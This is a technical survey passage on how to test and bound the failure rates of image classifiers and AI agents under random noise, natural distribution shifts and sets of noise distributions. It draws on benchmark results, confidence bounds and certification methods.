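|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The brightness result is unsurprising, since the standard corruption makes images lighter and night makes them darker. Artificial snow predicted the effect of real snow well, even though the two look different to people. Artificial frost predicted the effect of real fog better than artificial fog did. Visual realism is therefore an unreliable guide to whether noise will predict failures.

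Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. A company that relied on artificial fog to choose a model for foggy roads would have had little evidence to guide its choice. Agnihotri and colleagues also compared raw scores without removing the effect of ordinary accuracy.

A high correlation also doesn't show that a guarantee holds on real data. Suppose three models fail on 1%, 2% and 3% of images with artificial snow, and on 3%, 6% and 9% of images with real snow. The correlation is perfect, so the artificial snow ranks the models correctly. But a guarantee that the third model fails on at most 3% of snowy images would be false, because its failure rate on real snow is three times that.

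Older corruption tests may also overstate how well current models handle unfamiliar corruptions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows that the web images used to train many of these models already contain blur, noise and compression damage, so a good score on such corruptions may reflect familiarity with them. The paper introduces six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, which separated the models much more clearly.

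Whether the model saw the noise in training matters only if the noise stands in for changes the model hasn't seen. If a camera produces blur, a model that handles blur well because it trained on many blurred images is just as useful as one that handles it well without that training. The mosaics have the opposite weakness, because the failure rate on them doesn't predict the failure rate on images a camera will produce.

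Newer evidence on adversarial changes agrees with the 2020 result. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models, which connect images with text, including the widely used CLIP and versions of it trained to resist small adversarial changes. The resistant versions did worse than ordinary CLIP on difficult natural photographs and on objects with misleading labels physically attached, although their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was comparable. SigLIP2, a newer family of models, did best overall.

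But these failure rates don't predict how often a model will fail in use. The difficult photographs came from ImageNet-A, whose makers kept only images that a ResNet-50 network got wrong. The photographs are real, but this selection makes hard cases far more common than they are in use. The selection also depends on the network used. Taori and colleagues found that, for models better than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

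### Language models and real users

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used Wikipedia's edit history as a large source of natural changes to text. Many reading tests consist of questions about Wikipedia passages. Wu and colleagues replaced each passage with a version that a human editor had revised, provided the answer still appeared in it.

On one widely used family of tests, the edits lowered the scores of 16 older reading models by at most about 3%. On seven other tests, 13 open chat models lost more, with average losses ranging from 3.9% on yes-or-no questions to 22.2% on questions that require steps such as counting or arithmetic. Some of that loss may come from edits that changed the right answer. Two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, checked 210 edited passages on which an older model had failed and judged 86% of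 them valid, but they did not check the test with the 22.2% loss.

In this study, artificial changes transferred to real ones better than in the 2020 image study. Training six older models on artificially altered text usually made them more robust to real edits, and sometimes helped more than training on real edits did.

Conversations are harder to imitate. Many agent tests use a language model to play the customer, and this simulated user is a generator, like a paraphrasing model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people but 77.8% of the time with the most lenient simulator, so a tester who used that simulator would have underestimated the agent's failure rate.

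The simulators were too helpful. They supplied all the details at once, rarely showed impatience and wrote long, polite messages. Only 1% of a GPT-4o simulator's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's messages.

A simulator can behave unlike people and still predict success fairly well. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between success rates with simulated and real users across the levels. For GPT-4o the average gap was 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between separate groups of people.

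*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing the simulator moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulators were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a guarantee based on simulated users would be least reliable for those customers.

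The forecasts were worse in medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of symptoms and asked what care they needed and which conditions might be responsible. Some had help from one of three language models. Language models simulating patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but real users did so less than 34.5% of the time.

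Bean and colleagues also checked whether the scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were easy for real ones. If the simulation were accurate, a scenario with a simulated score 30 points higher than another's would have a real score about 30 points higher. For choosing the right kind of care, the real difference was only 6 to 10 points, depending on the model. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated. The three assistants are now old, but newer ones would also need a check with real people, since the problem lay partly in what users told the assistants and which suggestions they followed.

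The older conclusion therefore still holds, but in a narrower form. For images, average performance under varied noise predicts moderately well which models will do better under real changes, though not for every change, and a good result under noise cannot replace a test on the shift in question. For conversations, Zhou and colleagues and Bean and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a gap between simulators and people, because they gave both the same tasks. None of the newer vision studies repeats the 2020 effective-robustness correlation on current vision-language models, so it remains unclear how much noise tests add to what ordinary accuracy already predicts for those models.

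### Real shifts as the perturbation model

Testers can also skip artificial noise and draw the variations from real data. They divide the data into groups by hospital, camera, month or kind of user. A random variation then comes from picking a group and drawing an input from it:

$$K(x' \mid x) = \sum_g q(g)\, D_g(x' \mid x).$$

Here $q(g)$ is the probability of group $g$, and $D_g(x' \mid x)$ is the distribution of versions of $x$ in that group. If $x$ is a stop sign, the versions are photographs of that sign from different cameras. Patients rarely have the same scan at several hospitals, so a tester working with medical scans might define $x$ as a type of case, such as a wrist fracture in an adult. The guarantee then applies to types of case, averaged over the patients within each.

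This approach is strong because it tests models on real changes in the combinations in which they occur. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) tested models that describe products for blind and low-vision people, whose photographs can be blurred, rotated, badly framed and poorly lit. The best model was only 75% accurate on low-quality photographs, and some products, such as cans with rounded labels, were especially difficult. Testing on clean product photographs with added blur would miss many of these problems.

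Text can also have more than one problem at once. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, tested typing errors and second-language style both separately and together, because a result for one may not hold for a message that contains both. Real messages from second-language writers already combine the two in the proportions that occur in practice.

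The main limit is the number of independent groups, such as hospitals. Suppose a system performs acceptably at 12 randomly chosen hospitals, with 10,000 scans from each. The 120,000 scans give precise failure rates for those hospitals, but a sample of only 12 for predicting how the system will perform at a new one. By the Clopper–Pearson bound, up to 22% of hospitals could still have an unacceptable failure rate, at 95% confidence. To bring that bound below 5%, the system would have to perform acceptably at all of 59 randomly chosen hospitals. Generalizing from months is harder, because neighboring months resemble each other and nobody can draw next year's months at random.

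Testers also can't set the severity of a natural shift, for example by choosing a hospital whose data is exactly twice as unusual. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that models which handle both images and text lose more performance as natural shifts become more severe, just as they do with stronger artificial blur. Testers can therefore still rank the natural shifts they have by severity.

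It can also be hard to tell what causes a difference between groups. A model may fail more often at one hospital because of the scanner, because the patients are sicker or because the doctors label scans differently. For their natural test sets, Taori and colleagues chose datasets with thoroughly reviewed labels, so that a loss of accuracy would not simply reflect wrong labels.

Finally, past shifts don't cover future ones. Data from 2024 and 2025 can't show how a classifier will handle a road sign introduced in 2027. Mathematical bounds over a set of possible shifts can cover some changes nobody has seen, but someone still has to choose the set.

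### Fitting the scale and testing the forecast

Artificial noise can be set to a chosen scale and tested in as many trials as needed, but natural shifts are the changes that actually occur in the data. Testers can use some of these shifts to set the scale of the noise and others to check whether tests with that noise predict how the system handles real changes.

Researchers start by collecting pairs, each with an original input and a naturally changed version that has the same correct answer. Wikipedia's edit history supplies such pairs for text. For spelling, *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) uses a dictionary of misspellings people have made. Image pairs often have to be photographed for the purpose. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) could not run its main test on 543 real low-light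 photographs because they had no well-lit counterparts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers photograph 1,000 stop signs with a reference camera and six other cameras. They use three of the six to measure how much blur a different camera typically adds, and set the scale of their artificial blur to match. At this scale, the classifier misreads 2.0% of the artificially blurred reference photographs. The engineers write down 2.0% as their forecast before looking at the classifier's results for the remaining three cameras.

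| Held-out camera | Forecast | Signs misread, out of 1,000 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2.0% | 21 | 1.3–3.2% |
| E | 2.0% | 18 | 1.1–2.8% |
| F, used at night | 2.0% | 64 | 5.0–8.1% |

The forecast is consistent with the results for D and E but much too low for F. The engineers can limit the guarantee to daytime cameras or add darkness to the perturbation model. If they add darkness, they need a different night camera for the next test, because F has influenced their choice of noise.

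They have to hold out whole cameras. If they held out a random half of the photographs instead, every camera would appear in both halves, and the test would not show what happens with a new camera. Zhou and colleagues give the same advice for simulated users, recommending one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and a separate set to evaluate it.

The forecast also has to hold for difficult starting inputs, because a smoothed guarantee covers even the worst one. The figures for D and E are averages over all 1,000 signs. If the predicted failure rate on snow-covered signs is 4% using artificial blur, but the real rate is 15%, the guarantee is wrong even though the averages agree. So the engineers should compare the rates separately for snow, dusk and daylight, which takes many more photographs.

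Sometimes a single scale isn't enough. Wu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the size of an edit and whether a model failed. The location of the edit mattered more. Among answerable questions, editors had left the sentence containing the answer unchanged in 71.5% of the cases where all the older models succeeded, but in only 34.5% of the cases where at least one began to fail. Artificial edits with the right average size but random positions could give the wrong failure rate, so the tester would need to fit the positions too.

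Paraphrases and simulated users may have no physical quantity to measure. A tester can instead adjust the generator until the system under test fails as often on generated inputs as on the real data reserved for fitting. The setting then depends on the system, so the tester has to repeat the fit after retraining the system.

Making the generator look more human does not replace checking it against real data. Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people, then tested it on 50 tasks. Some features of its messages became more human, but the average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

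The comparison also needs a way of judging success that works equally well for simulated and real users. In the same study, people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had marked as failures. If a tester used the automatic check for simulated users and customers' own ratings for real ones, the difference between the two methods could easily hide or exaggerate the difference between the users.

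After deployment, each new month or camera provides another held-out shift for testing the perturbation model. A company that deploys agents can use the same logs to identify which kinds of noise occur and to check its predicted failure rates. If a company records its forecast before each month begins, an outdated perturbation model will show up as a growing gap between forecast and observed failures.

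## When the noise distribution is not known

Logs from a deployed system can correct a perturbation model, but a guarantee written before deployment has to do without them. A developer may know that photographs will be somewhat darker in use, or that customers will phrase questions differently, without knowing how often. Instead of guessing one distribution, the developer can state a set $\mathcal{P}_x$ of distributions for each starting input and require the system to pass under all of them:

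$$\text{for every } x \in X \text{ and every } Q \in \mathcal{P}_x: \quad \Pr_{x' \sim Q}\left[\text{the system fails on } x'\right] \le \delta.$$

This is the main technical reply to the objection that the choice of $K$ is arbitrary. Its value depends on the set, which may leave out the distribution that occurs in use if it is too small, or be impossible for any system to pass if it is too large.

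### The lowest score over a set

Wang and colleagues propose a measure called non-parametric probabilistic robustness. For a starting input $x$ with correct answer $y$ and a classifier $h$, it is

$$\inf_{Q \in \mathcal{P}_x} \Pr_{x' \sim Q}\left[h(x') = y\right],$$

the lowest probability of a correct answer under any distribution in the set. (The infimum is the minimum, or the value the probabilities approach if none of them reaches it.) Every distribution in the set must keep its changes within a fixed budget, such as 16 grey levels per channel value.

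They prove that this measure lies between two familiar ones:

$$\text{worst-case robustness} \;\le\; \text{non-parametric robustness} \;\le\; \text{robustness under one fixed } K \text{ in the set}.$$

The second inequality holds because the lowest value in a set can't exceed any other value in it. For the first, if some change within the budget causes an error, worst-case robustness is 0, and no probability is lower. If no such change exists, every distribution gives a probability of 1.

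If the budget is the only restriction on the set of distributions, the set includes distributions that always produce the same change. When that change makes the classifier fail, the classifier is never right under that distribution. The measure is therefore 0 whenever a single failing change exists within the budget, which makes it identical to worst-case robustness.

A useful set of distributions has to limit how strongly they can concentrate on failures. Banning distributions that put all their probability on one point isn't enough. If the failures fill even a tiny region, the system also has a probability of 0 of meeting the specification under a distribution spread evenly over that region.

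### Searching for a bad distribution

Nobody can try every distribution, so Wang and colleagues search for one that makes the classifier perform poorly. They model the noise as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, seven in the main experiments. For each image, a small neural network sets the mixture's weights, centers and spreads. They draw a coarse pattern from the mixture, enlarge it to the size of the image and limit it to the perturbation budget. They train the small network to make the classifier less sure of the correct answer on training images, then draw fresh noise for test images and count the classifier's correct answers.

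The table shows the results for two of their four classifiers, with a budget of 16 grey levels. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are collections of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes. Each figure is the percentage of images that the classifier still got right under noise or attack, out of those it got right without either.

| Images | Classifier | Learned noise | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Strongest attack |
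|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 76.3 | 95.3 | 97.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 86.8 | 92.4 | 94.9 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 58.7 | 86.5 | 91.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 | 58.9 | 80.7 | 86.8 | 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet18 | 53.2 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet50 | 64.5 | 92.1 | 95.2 | 0.0 |

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, replacing Gaussian noise with learned noise within the same budget raises the failure rate from 4.7% to 23.7%. A developer who tested only with Gaussian noise would miss most of these failures.

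The learned score can overestimate the true minimum but not underestimate it, because there may be a worse distribution than the one the search finds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their restricted family of mixtures may miss the minimum. Their other experiments suggest that the gap is large. The main experiments used 50 rounds of training, but on a small set of CIFAR-10 images, extending the search from 100 to 500 rounds lowered the score for a three-part mixture from 39% to 25%.

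The search method also affects the score. The 76.3 in the table comes from noise that can depend on both the image and its correct label. For the same classifier, noise that depends only on the label gave 64.9, and noise that ignores both gave 73.3. If each search had found its minimum, the first score would be no higher than the other two, because noise that can use more information can also ignore it. These figures contradict Wang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger dependence consistently lowers the score. When they generated label-dependent noise at full size instead of enlarging a coarse pattern, the score fell to 36.9. They left that version out of the main experiments because its training was unstable and it was unlikely to work for larger images.

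Comparisons between classifiers are also unreliable, because the small network that sets the noise takes as input image features computed by the classifier under test. On CIFAR-10, ResNet50 appeared about 10 points more robust than ResNet18 when each classifier supplied its own features. The gap shrank to about 4 points when the network used ResNet18's features for both classifiers, and to 0.4 points when it used ResNet50's. Much of ResNet50's apparent advantage may therefore come from a less effective search.

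Like the generators of distracting tools for agents, the search can show that a system is fragile but not that it is safe under every distribution in the set.

The budget can also exclude ordinary changes such as motion blur, which can alter a pixel by more than 16 grey levels. On Tiny ImageNet, mild motion blur left ResNet18 with only 33.8% of its correct answers, compared with 53.2% under learned noise.

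### Proving a bound over a set

Berrada and colleagues calculate a bound that holds for every distribution in their set. In one experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits had to give low confidence to unfamiliar images, even with noise added. The noise could have any distribution, provided that it changed each pixel by at most 4% of the full range, averaged zero, was independent between pixels, and had tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1.

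They measured success by the probability that the detector tells a random unfamiliar image from a random familiar one, which is 50% for guessing. They could guarantee 5.4% using only the 4% limit, and 23.2% using all four conditions. The proof is sound, but even the higher guarantee is worse than guessing. The detector's actual performance may be much better.

The condition on the tails adds nothing here, because any noise that averages zero and stays within 4% already meets it. The improvement must come from the zero average and the independence between pixels. Bach and colleagues dispute the independence assumption for linear programs, and it also fails for blur, shadows and fog. Berrada and colleagues warn that a poor model of uncertainty can make a system look more reliable than it is. Proving a bound over a set doesn't remove that risk if the set rests on a false assumption.

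### Limiting how much likelier an input can become

A different kind of set comes from online learning, in which a program makes a series of predictions and learns from each result. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) let an adversary choose the distribution of each input after seeing everything so far. An unrestricted adversary can defeat the learner even on the simple task of finding a cutoff on a line, so they require that no group of inputs be more than a fixed number of times as likely as under a uniform distribution. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) notes that its results for such adversaries also hold when any other known distribution replaces the uniform one.

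For a smoothed guarantee, the known distribution can be the perturbation model $K$ that the tester samples from. The set then contains every distribution $Q$ with

$$Q(A) \le B \cdot K_s(A \mid x) \quad \text{for every group } A \text{ of changed inputs}.$$

This is a density-ratio bound. With $B = 10$, night photographs that make up 2% of the tester's variations can make up at most 20% of those in use. If $A$ is the group of variations on which the system fails, and it has probability $p$ under $K$, the definition implies that the failure probability under $Q$ is at most $Bp$. This limit is the smallest possible when $Bp$ is at most 1, because the set then includes a distribution that makes every failing variation exactly $B$ times as likely.

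Covering distributions other than $K$ requires more testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails at most 1% of the time under $K$ itself, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure. Covering every distribution up to ten times as concentrated as $K$ takes about 3,000 trials, and covering those up to 100 times as concentrated takes about 30,000. The increase is much smaller in online learning, where the number of extra mistakes that Haghtalab and colleagues allow for grows only with the logarithm of $B$.

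Changing the generator's temperature shows how the choice of $K$ affects $B$. In the earlier example of three paraphrases, the one that caused failures had a probability of 5% at temperature 1 and 0.45% at temperature 0.5. Testing at temperature 0.5 requires a $B$ of about 11 to cover use at temperature 1, while testing at temperature 1 requires only 1.26 to cover use at 0.5. A broad distribution is therefore better for testing, because it samples unusual variations more often.

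This approach works best when a few numbers or a list of cases describe the changes. Suppose the real noise has a standard deviation 10% smaller than the tester's. For a single number such as brightness, a $B$ of 1.11 is enough. For independent noise on all 150,528 channel values of a color image, the factors multiply, and $B$ has almost 6,900 digits. This makes the bound useless, although slightly weaker noise would probably cause fewer failures. If the real noise is 10% stronger instead, no finite $B$ works even for a single number, because the ratio of the real noise's probability density to the tester's grows without limit at extreme values.

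Agents have a similar problem. If someone can double the probability of any tool result at each of 50 calls, a particular sequence of results can become $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) times more likely. A tester can avoid this exponential factor if failures come from single bad results. If each call in testing returns a bad result with probability at most $p$, whatever happened before, then a run with doubled probabilities contains a bad result with probability at most $50 \times 2p = 100p$.

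### Choosing the worst of many random draws

The density-ratio bound also shows how well a smoothed guarantee protects against a search. An optimization-selected input is one found by searching for a certain result instead of drawn at random. The simplest search draws $N$ variations from $K$, tries them all, and keeps the one that works best for the searcher.

The chosen variation can belong to a group $A$ only if at least one of the $N$ draws does, which has probability at most $N$ times the probability of $A$, so the density ratio is at most $N$. For a system that fails on one variation in 10,000, the upper bound $Np$ and the exact chance of finding a failure are as follows.

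| Draws, N | Chance that at least one draw fails | Limit from the density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 100% |

At 10,000 draws, the limit reaches 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection. A searcher who can recognize failures has a 63% chance of finding one. To keep the limit at 1% against this search, the failure rate would have to be one in a million, and establishing that takes about three million trials without a failure. A search that selects by something unrelated to failure, such as the length of a paraphrase, may do no harm, but the tester would have to show that it is unrelated.

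The connection also works in the other direction. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an input drawn from any distribution with ratio at most $B$ can be treated as one of $k$ independent draws from the uniform distribution, except with probability $(1-1/B)^k$. Someone choosing from 459 uniform draws can thus imitate any distribution with a ratio of 100, apart from a 1% chance that no draw is suitable. In practice, a larger $B$ corresponds to a searcher who can make more random draws.

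An attacker who uses the classifier's internal calculations to search for a failing change has no such limit, because the search can find inputs that random sampling would almost never produce. Robey and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that classified 88.6% of test images correctly under at least 99 of 100 random changes of up to 8 grey levels. Its accuracy was 0.7% under an attack restricted to changes of the same maximum size.

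### Limiting how far inputs can move

A density-ratio bound fails if real use produces inputs that have zero probability under the test distribution, because any multiple of zero is still zero. This happens if every photograph from a new camera has a tint that test photographs never have. The new photographs may still be very similar to the old ones, and Wasserstein distance accounts for this similarity. It is the smallest average distance that inputs from one distribution must be moved to turn it into the other.

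Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use this distance to guarantee the accuracy of a classifier that adds noise to its own input. Suppose that the shift has a Wasserstein distance of at most $\varepsilon$ and leaves the correct labels unchanged. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, accuracy can then fall by at most

$$\psi(\varepsilon) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

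The proof pairs each original image with its shifted version. If the two are close, the noise often turns them into the same image, so the classifier gives the same answer for both. The formula gives the largest possible difference for a pair at distance $\varepsilon$. Its curve flattens as the distance grows, so the average difference over many pairs can't exceed the formula's value at their average distance.

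Kumar and colleagues, for example, measure a color shift by how many times it doubles or halves each of the three channels before rescaling the image. If the classifier adds noise with a standard deviation of half a doubling, an average shift of a tenth of a doubling can lower accuracy by at most 8 percentage points. Another version keeps only one randomly chosen color channel, so its guaranteed accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 holds for any shift in the balance of colors.

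The method needs little computation because it classifies one noisy copy of each image instead of taking a vote over many. But, as in randomized smoothing, the guarantee covers only the classifier with the added noise. A proof for the classifier without noise would need a bound on how fast the network's output can change, and such bounds are usually too loose to be useful for deep networks.

The guarantee is also about averages. A shift that averages a tenth of a doubling could leave 90% of images unchanged and shift the other 10% by a full doubling. If the shifted images are all stop signs in snow, accuracy on those signs could collapse while overall accuracy stays above the limit. For a smoothed guarantee, we can apply the theorem separately to the variations of each starting input. The failure probability is then at most $\delta + \psi(\varepsilon)$.

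The Wasserstein bound adds a loss to the failure rate, whereas a density-ratio bound multiplies the rate, which matters when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of variations. With a density ratio of 2, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.2%. With a shift only a tenth as large as the noise, the Wasserstein limit is 4.1%. For rare failures, the Wasserstein bound is therefore useful only if the shift is tiny or the classifier can tolerate a lot of noise.

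An advantage of Wasserstein distance is that testers can estimate a safe limit from paired data, such as photographs of the same signs by two cameras, because the average distance within pairs is at least as large as the Wasserstein distance, apart from sampling error. But someone has to choose how to measure the distance between two images. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not suit more complicated changes, and leave weather and facial expressions to future work.

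### Measures between the average and the worst case

Other researchers keep one distribution but give more weight to its worst outcomes. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, argue that people usually want something between robustness to random changes and robustness to the worst change. For a loss $\ell$, a number that is larger for worse errors, they calculate

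$$\left(\mathbf{E}_{x' \sim K}\left[\ell(x')^q\right]\right)^{1/q}.$$

At $q = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $q$ grows, the largest losses dominate, and in the limit only the worst case counts. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, a failure rate of $p$ gives a score of $p^{1/q}$. A failure rate of 0.01% then scores 0.0001 at $q = 1$, 0.01 at $q = 2$, 0.1 at $q = 4$ and 0.91 at $q = 100$.

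Choosing $q$ for a stop-sign classifier is hard. Robey and colleagues criticize the measure because $q$ has no clear relation to how robust the system is. The measure is also hard to estimate when $q$ is large, since plain sampling rarely finds the few large losses that determine the result. Rice and colleagues move their samples gradually toward changes with higher losses, which gives much better estimates but no confidence limit like the Clopper–Pearson bound.

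Robey and colleagues use a tolerance $\rho$ that is easier to interpret. They ignore the worst fraction $\rho$ of the changes and report the highest loss among the rest. But the ignored changes can be disastrous. If 0.9% of changes make an agent pay out 10,000 dollars by mistake and the others cost nothing, the reported loss at a tolerance of 1% is zero.

For training, they replace this measure with the conditional value at risk, a quantity from finance that averages the loss over the worst share $\rho$ of cases instead of ignoring them. In the example, this average is 9,000 dollars. It is never lower than the measure it replaces, and it is easier to optimize.

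The conditional value at risk also gives a guarantee over a set of distributions. If no variation may become more than 100 times likelier, the average loss is highest when the 1% of variations with the highest loss become 100 times likelier and the rest get probability zero. The average loss over the worst 1% is therefore the highest average loss under any distribution with a density ratio of at most 100. In general, the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ is the highest average loss under any distribution with a density ratio of at most $B = 1/\rho$.

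These measures add little when a system can only pass or fail a condition, because each then depends only on the failure probability $p$, and a system with a lower $p$ never gets a worse score. They matter when some failures are worse than others.

### Whether the choice has only moved

Choosing a set of distributions instead of a single distribution is still somewhat arbitrary. The developer has to pick the budget, $B$ or $\varepsilon$, and the density-ratio bound also needs a $K$ to start from. No method avoids this, because allowing every distribution would bring back the worst case.

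But a set is easier to defend than a single distribution. With a single distribution, the developer has to get every probability right, because an error in either direction can make the failure rate wrong. A limit only has to be large enough, so if $B = 20$ would have been enough and the guarantee uses 50, the guarantee is still true, though weaker than necessary.

Sets are also easier to compare than distributions. Nobody can tell whether Gaussian or uniform noise is the harsher test of a particular system without trying both. But a set with a larger $B$ always contains the set with a smaller $B$, so if a developer chooses a lower $B$ to get a better result, readers can see that the set is smaller.

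The developer can leave the choice of $B$ to the reader. Suppose that a classifier makes no errors on 10,000 random variations of a photograph. Its failure probability under $K$ is then at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence. If the highest acceptable rate is 1%, the classifier passes under every distribution with a ratio of up to 33. The developer can publish this ratio instead of picking a $B$. A critic can then point to a condition that is more than 33 times as common in use as in the test, without having to argue that $K$ is unrealistic in general.

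Real data can settle such a dispute only by showing that $B$ is too small. If night photographs make up 1% of the test variations and 40% of the photographs in use, the ratio is at least 40, and a guarantee with a smaller $B$ doesn't cover that use. Such data can't prove that $B$ is large enough, because there is always a finer way to divide the data. For example, night photographs might be only 10 times as common in use as in the test, while night photographs in heavy rain are 60 times as common.

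## Testing whether a guarantee says anything

A guarantee can hold for every distribution in a large set and still be vacuous, meaning that it rules out no failure that anyone has reason to expect. For example, an agent that refuses every request satisfies the condition "no improper refunds" under any noise. Checking the mathematics won't reveal this problem, because the mathematics is correct. A reviewer can find it by testing systems of known quality and by inspecting samples from the perturbation model.

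### Systems that should fail

The easiest check is to test a trivial system, such as one that does nothing, always refuses or always gives the same answer. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returns empty responses succeeded on 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some tasks ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts doing nothing as a correct refusal. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that doing nothing passes 5 of 115 retail tasks. *MultiVerse* (2026), a newer benchmark, reports that a do-nothing agent passes none of its 397 validation tasks.

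A smoothed guarantee rules out the do-nothing agent more easily than an average does, because it requires a low failure rate on every starting input. If any listed customer is due a refund, the agent fails that case every time. The list also needs a customer who isn't due a refund, to rule out an agent that refunds everybody.

A system known to be fragile is a harder test. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues measured the probabilistic robustness of networks they had trained in different ways. The table shows results for one small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give its scores under uniform noise, with the largest change allowed to each channel value expressed as a share of the full range.

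| Training | Accuracy, unchanged images | Accuracy, strongest attack | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.08 | Noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 76.2% | 47.1% |
| On uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 90.9% | 70.5% |
| Against attacks | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.9% |

At a scale of 0.03, or about 8 grey levels, all three scores are near the maximum, even though two of the networks have no resistance to attack. The scores separate clearly only at larger scales. The ordinary version of ViT-L, a much larger network, still scored 88% at 0.12, compared with 97% to 98% for versions trained against attacks, so a scale that separates small networks may be too low to separate large ones.

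The high scores at 0.03 are accurate, since few random changes of that size cause errors. But they are weak evidence of security, because networks with no defense against attacks also score high. Reporting failure rates instead of success rates makes differences between networks easier to see. At 0.03, the ordinary network fails 2.4% of the time and the attack-trained one 0.4%, a sixfold difference.

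Averaging hides more failures. Even when 10% of an image's noisy copies were allowed to fail, no version of ResNet-18 met the limit on more than 99.1% of the images it had classified correctly, so none would pass a smoothed test that included all those images. Zhang and colleagues also drew only 100 noisy copies per image. Even if all 100 are classified correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 3%.

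The scores also count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything would score 100%, because it is right about every cat at any noise level. Zhang and colleagues exclude the other images because staying wrong is not useful robustness. That is reasonable, but readers also need the ordinary accuracy. Multiplying the score by this accuracy gives the share of all images classified correctly both with and without noise. At 0.03, this share is 92.6% for the ordinary network and 83.5% for the attack-trained one, which reverses their ranking by score alone.

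The certification software can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a way to make an earlier certifier overstate a model's robustness. The researchers trained a digit classifier without protection, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which should make no meaningful difference to its robustness. The certifier reported that 98.42% of the test digits were both correctly classified and robust, which is nearly all of the 98.45% that were correctly classified. A near-perfect certificate for an unprotected model is a reason to suspect the software.

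### Noise that is too weak or too strong

Noise that changes nothing relevant makes every system look good. Zhu and colleagues give the example of relu, a function that returns positive numbers unchanged and returns zero for negative ones. Testing a relu program only on random negative numbers would not catch a broken program that always returns zero.

Suppose a refund agent makes five tool calls per run, and each call fails with probability 0.1%. Only about 0.5% of runs contain a fault, so an agent that fails every one of those runs can still meet a 1% limit on failed runs. If the fault rate is realistic, the limit is a valid forecast of how often the agent will fail in use, but it doesn't show that the agent can handle faults. The tester should therefore publish how many runs contained a fault and how many of those failed. About five of 1,000 runs would contain a fault, and if the agent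 succeeded in all five, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on at most 45% of such runs.

Strong noise can change the correct answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 40% of the full range in every pixel. They tried to turn digits into other digits within that limit. People gave a new label to 37% of the images altered by a program and 88% of those altered by hand. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the program-altered images and 12% of the hand-altered ones. The certificate is mathematically correct, but for changes this large it guarantees some wrong answers.

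These figures show that a larger certified radius isn't always better. They don't measure how often noise changes the correct answer, because random noise would almost never draw a 5 over a 3. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that a standard attack on CIFAR-10 can also change what an image shows. Of 2,629 attacked images that a leading classifier got wrong, 727 were invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or added a different one.

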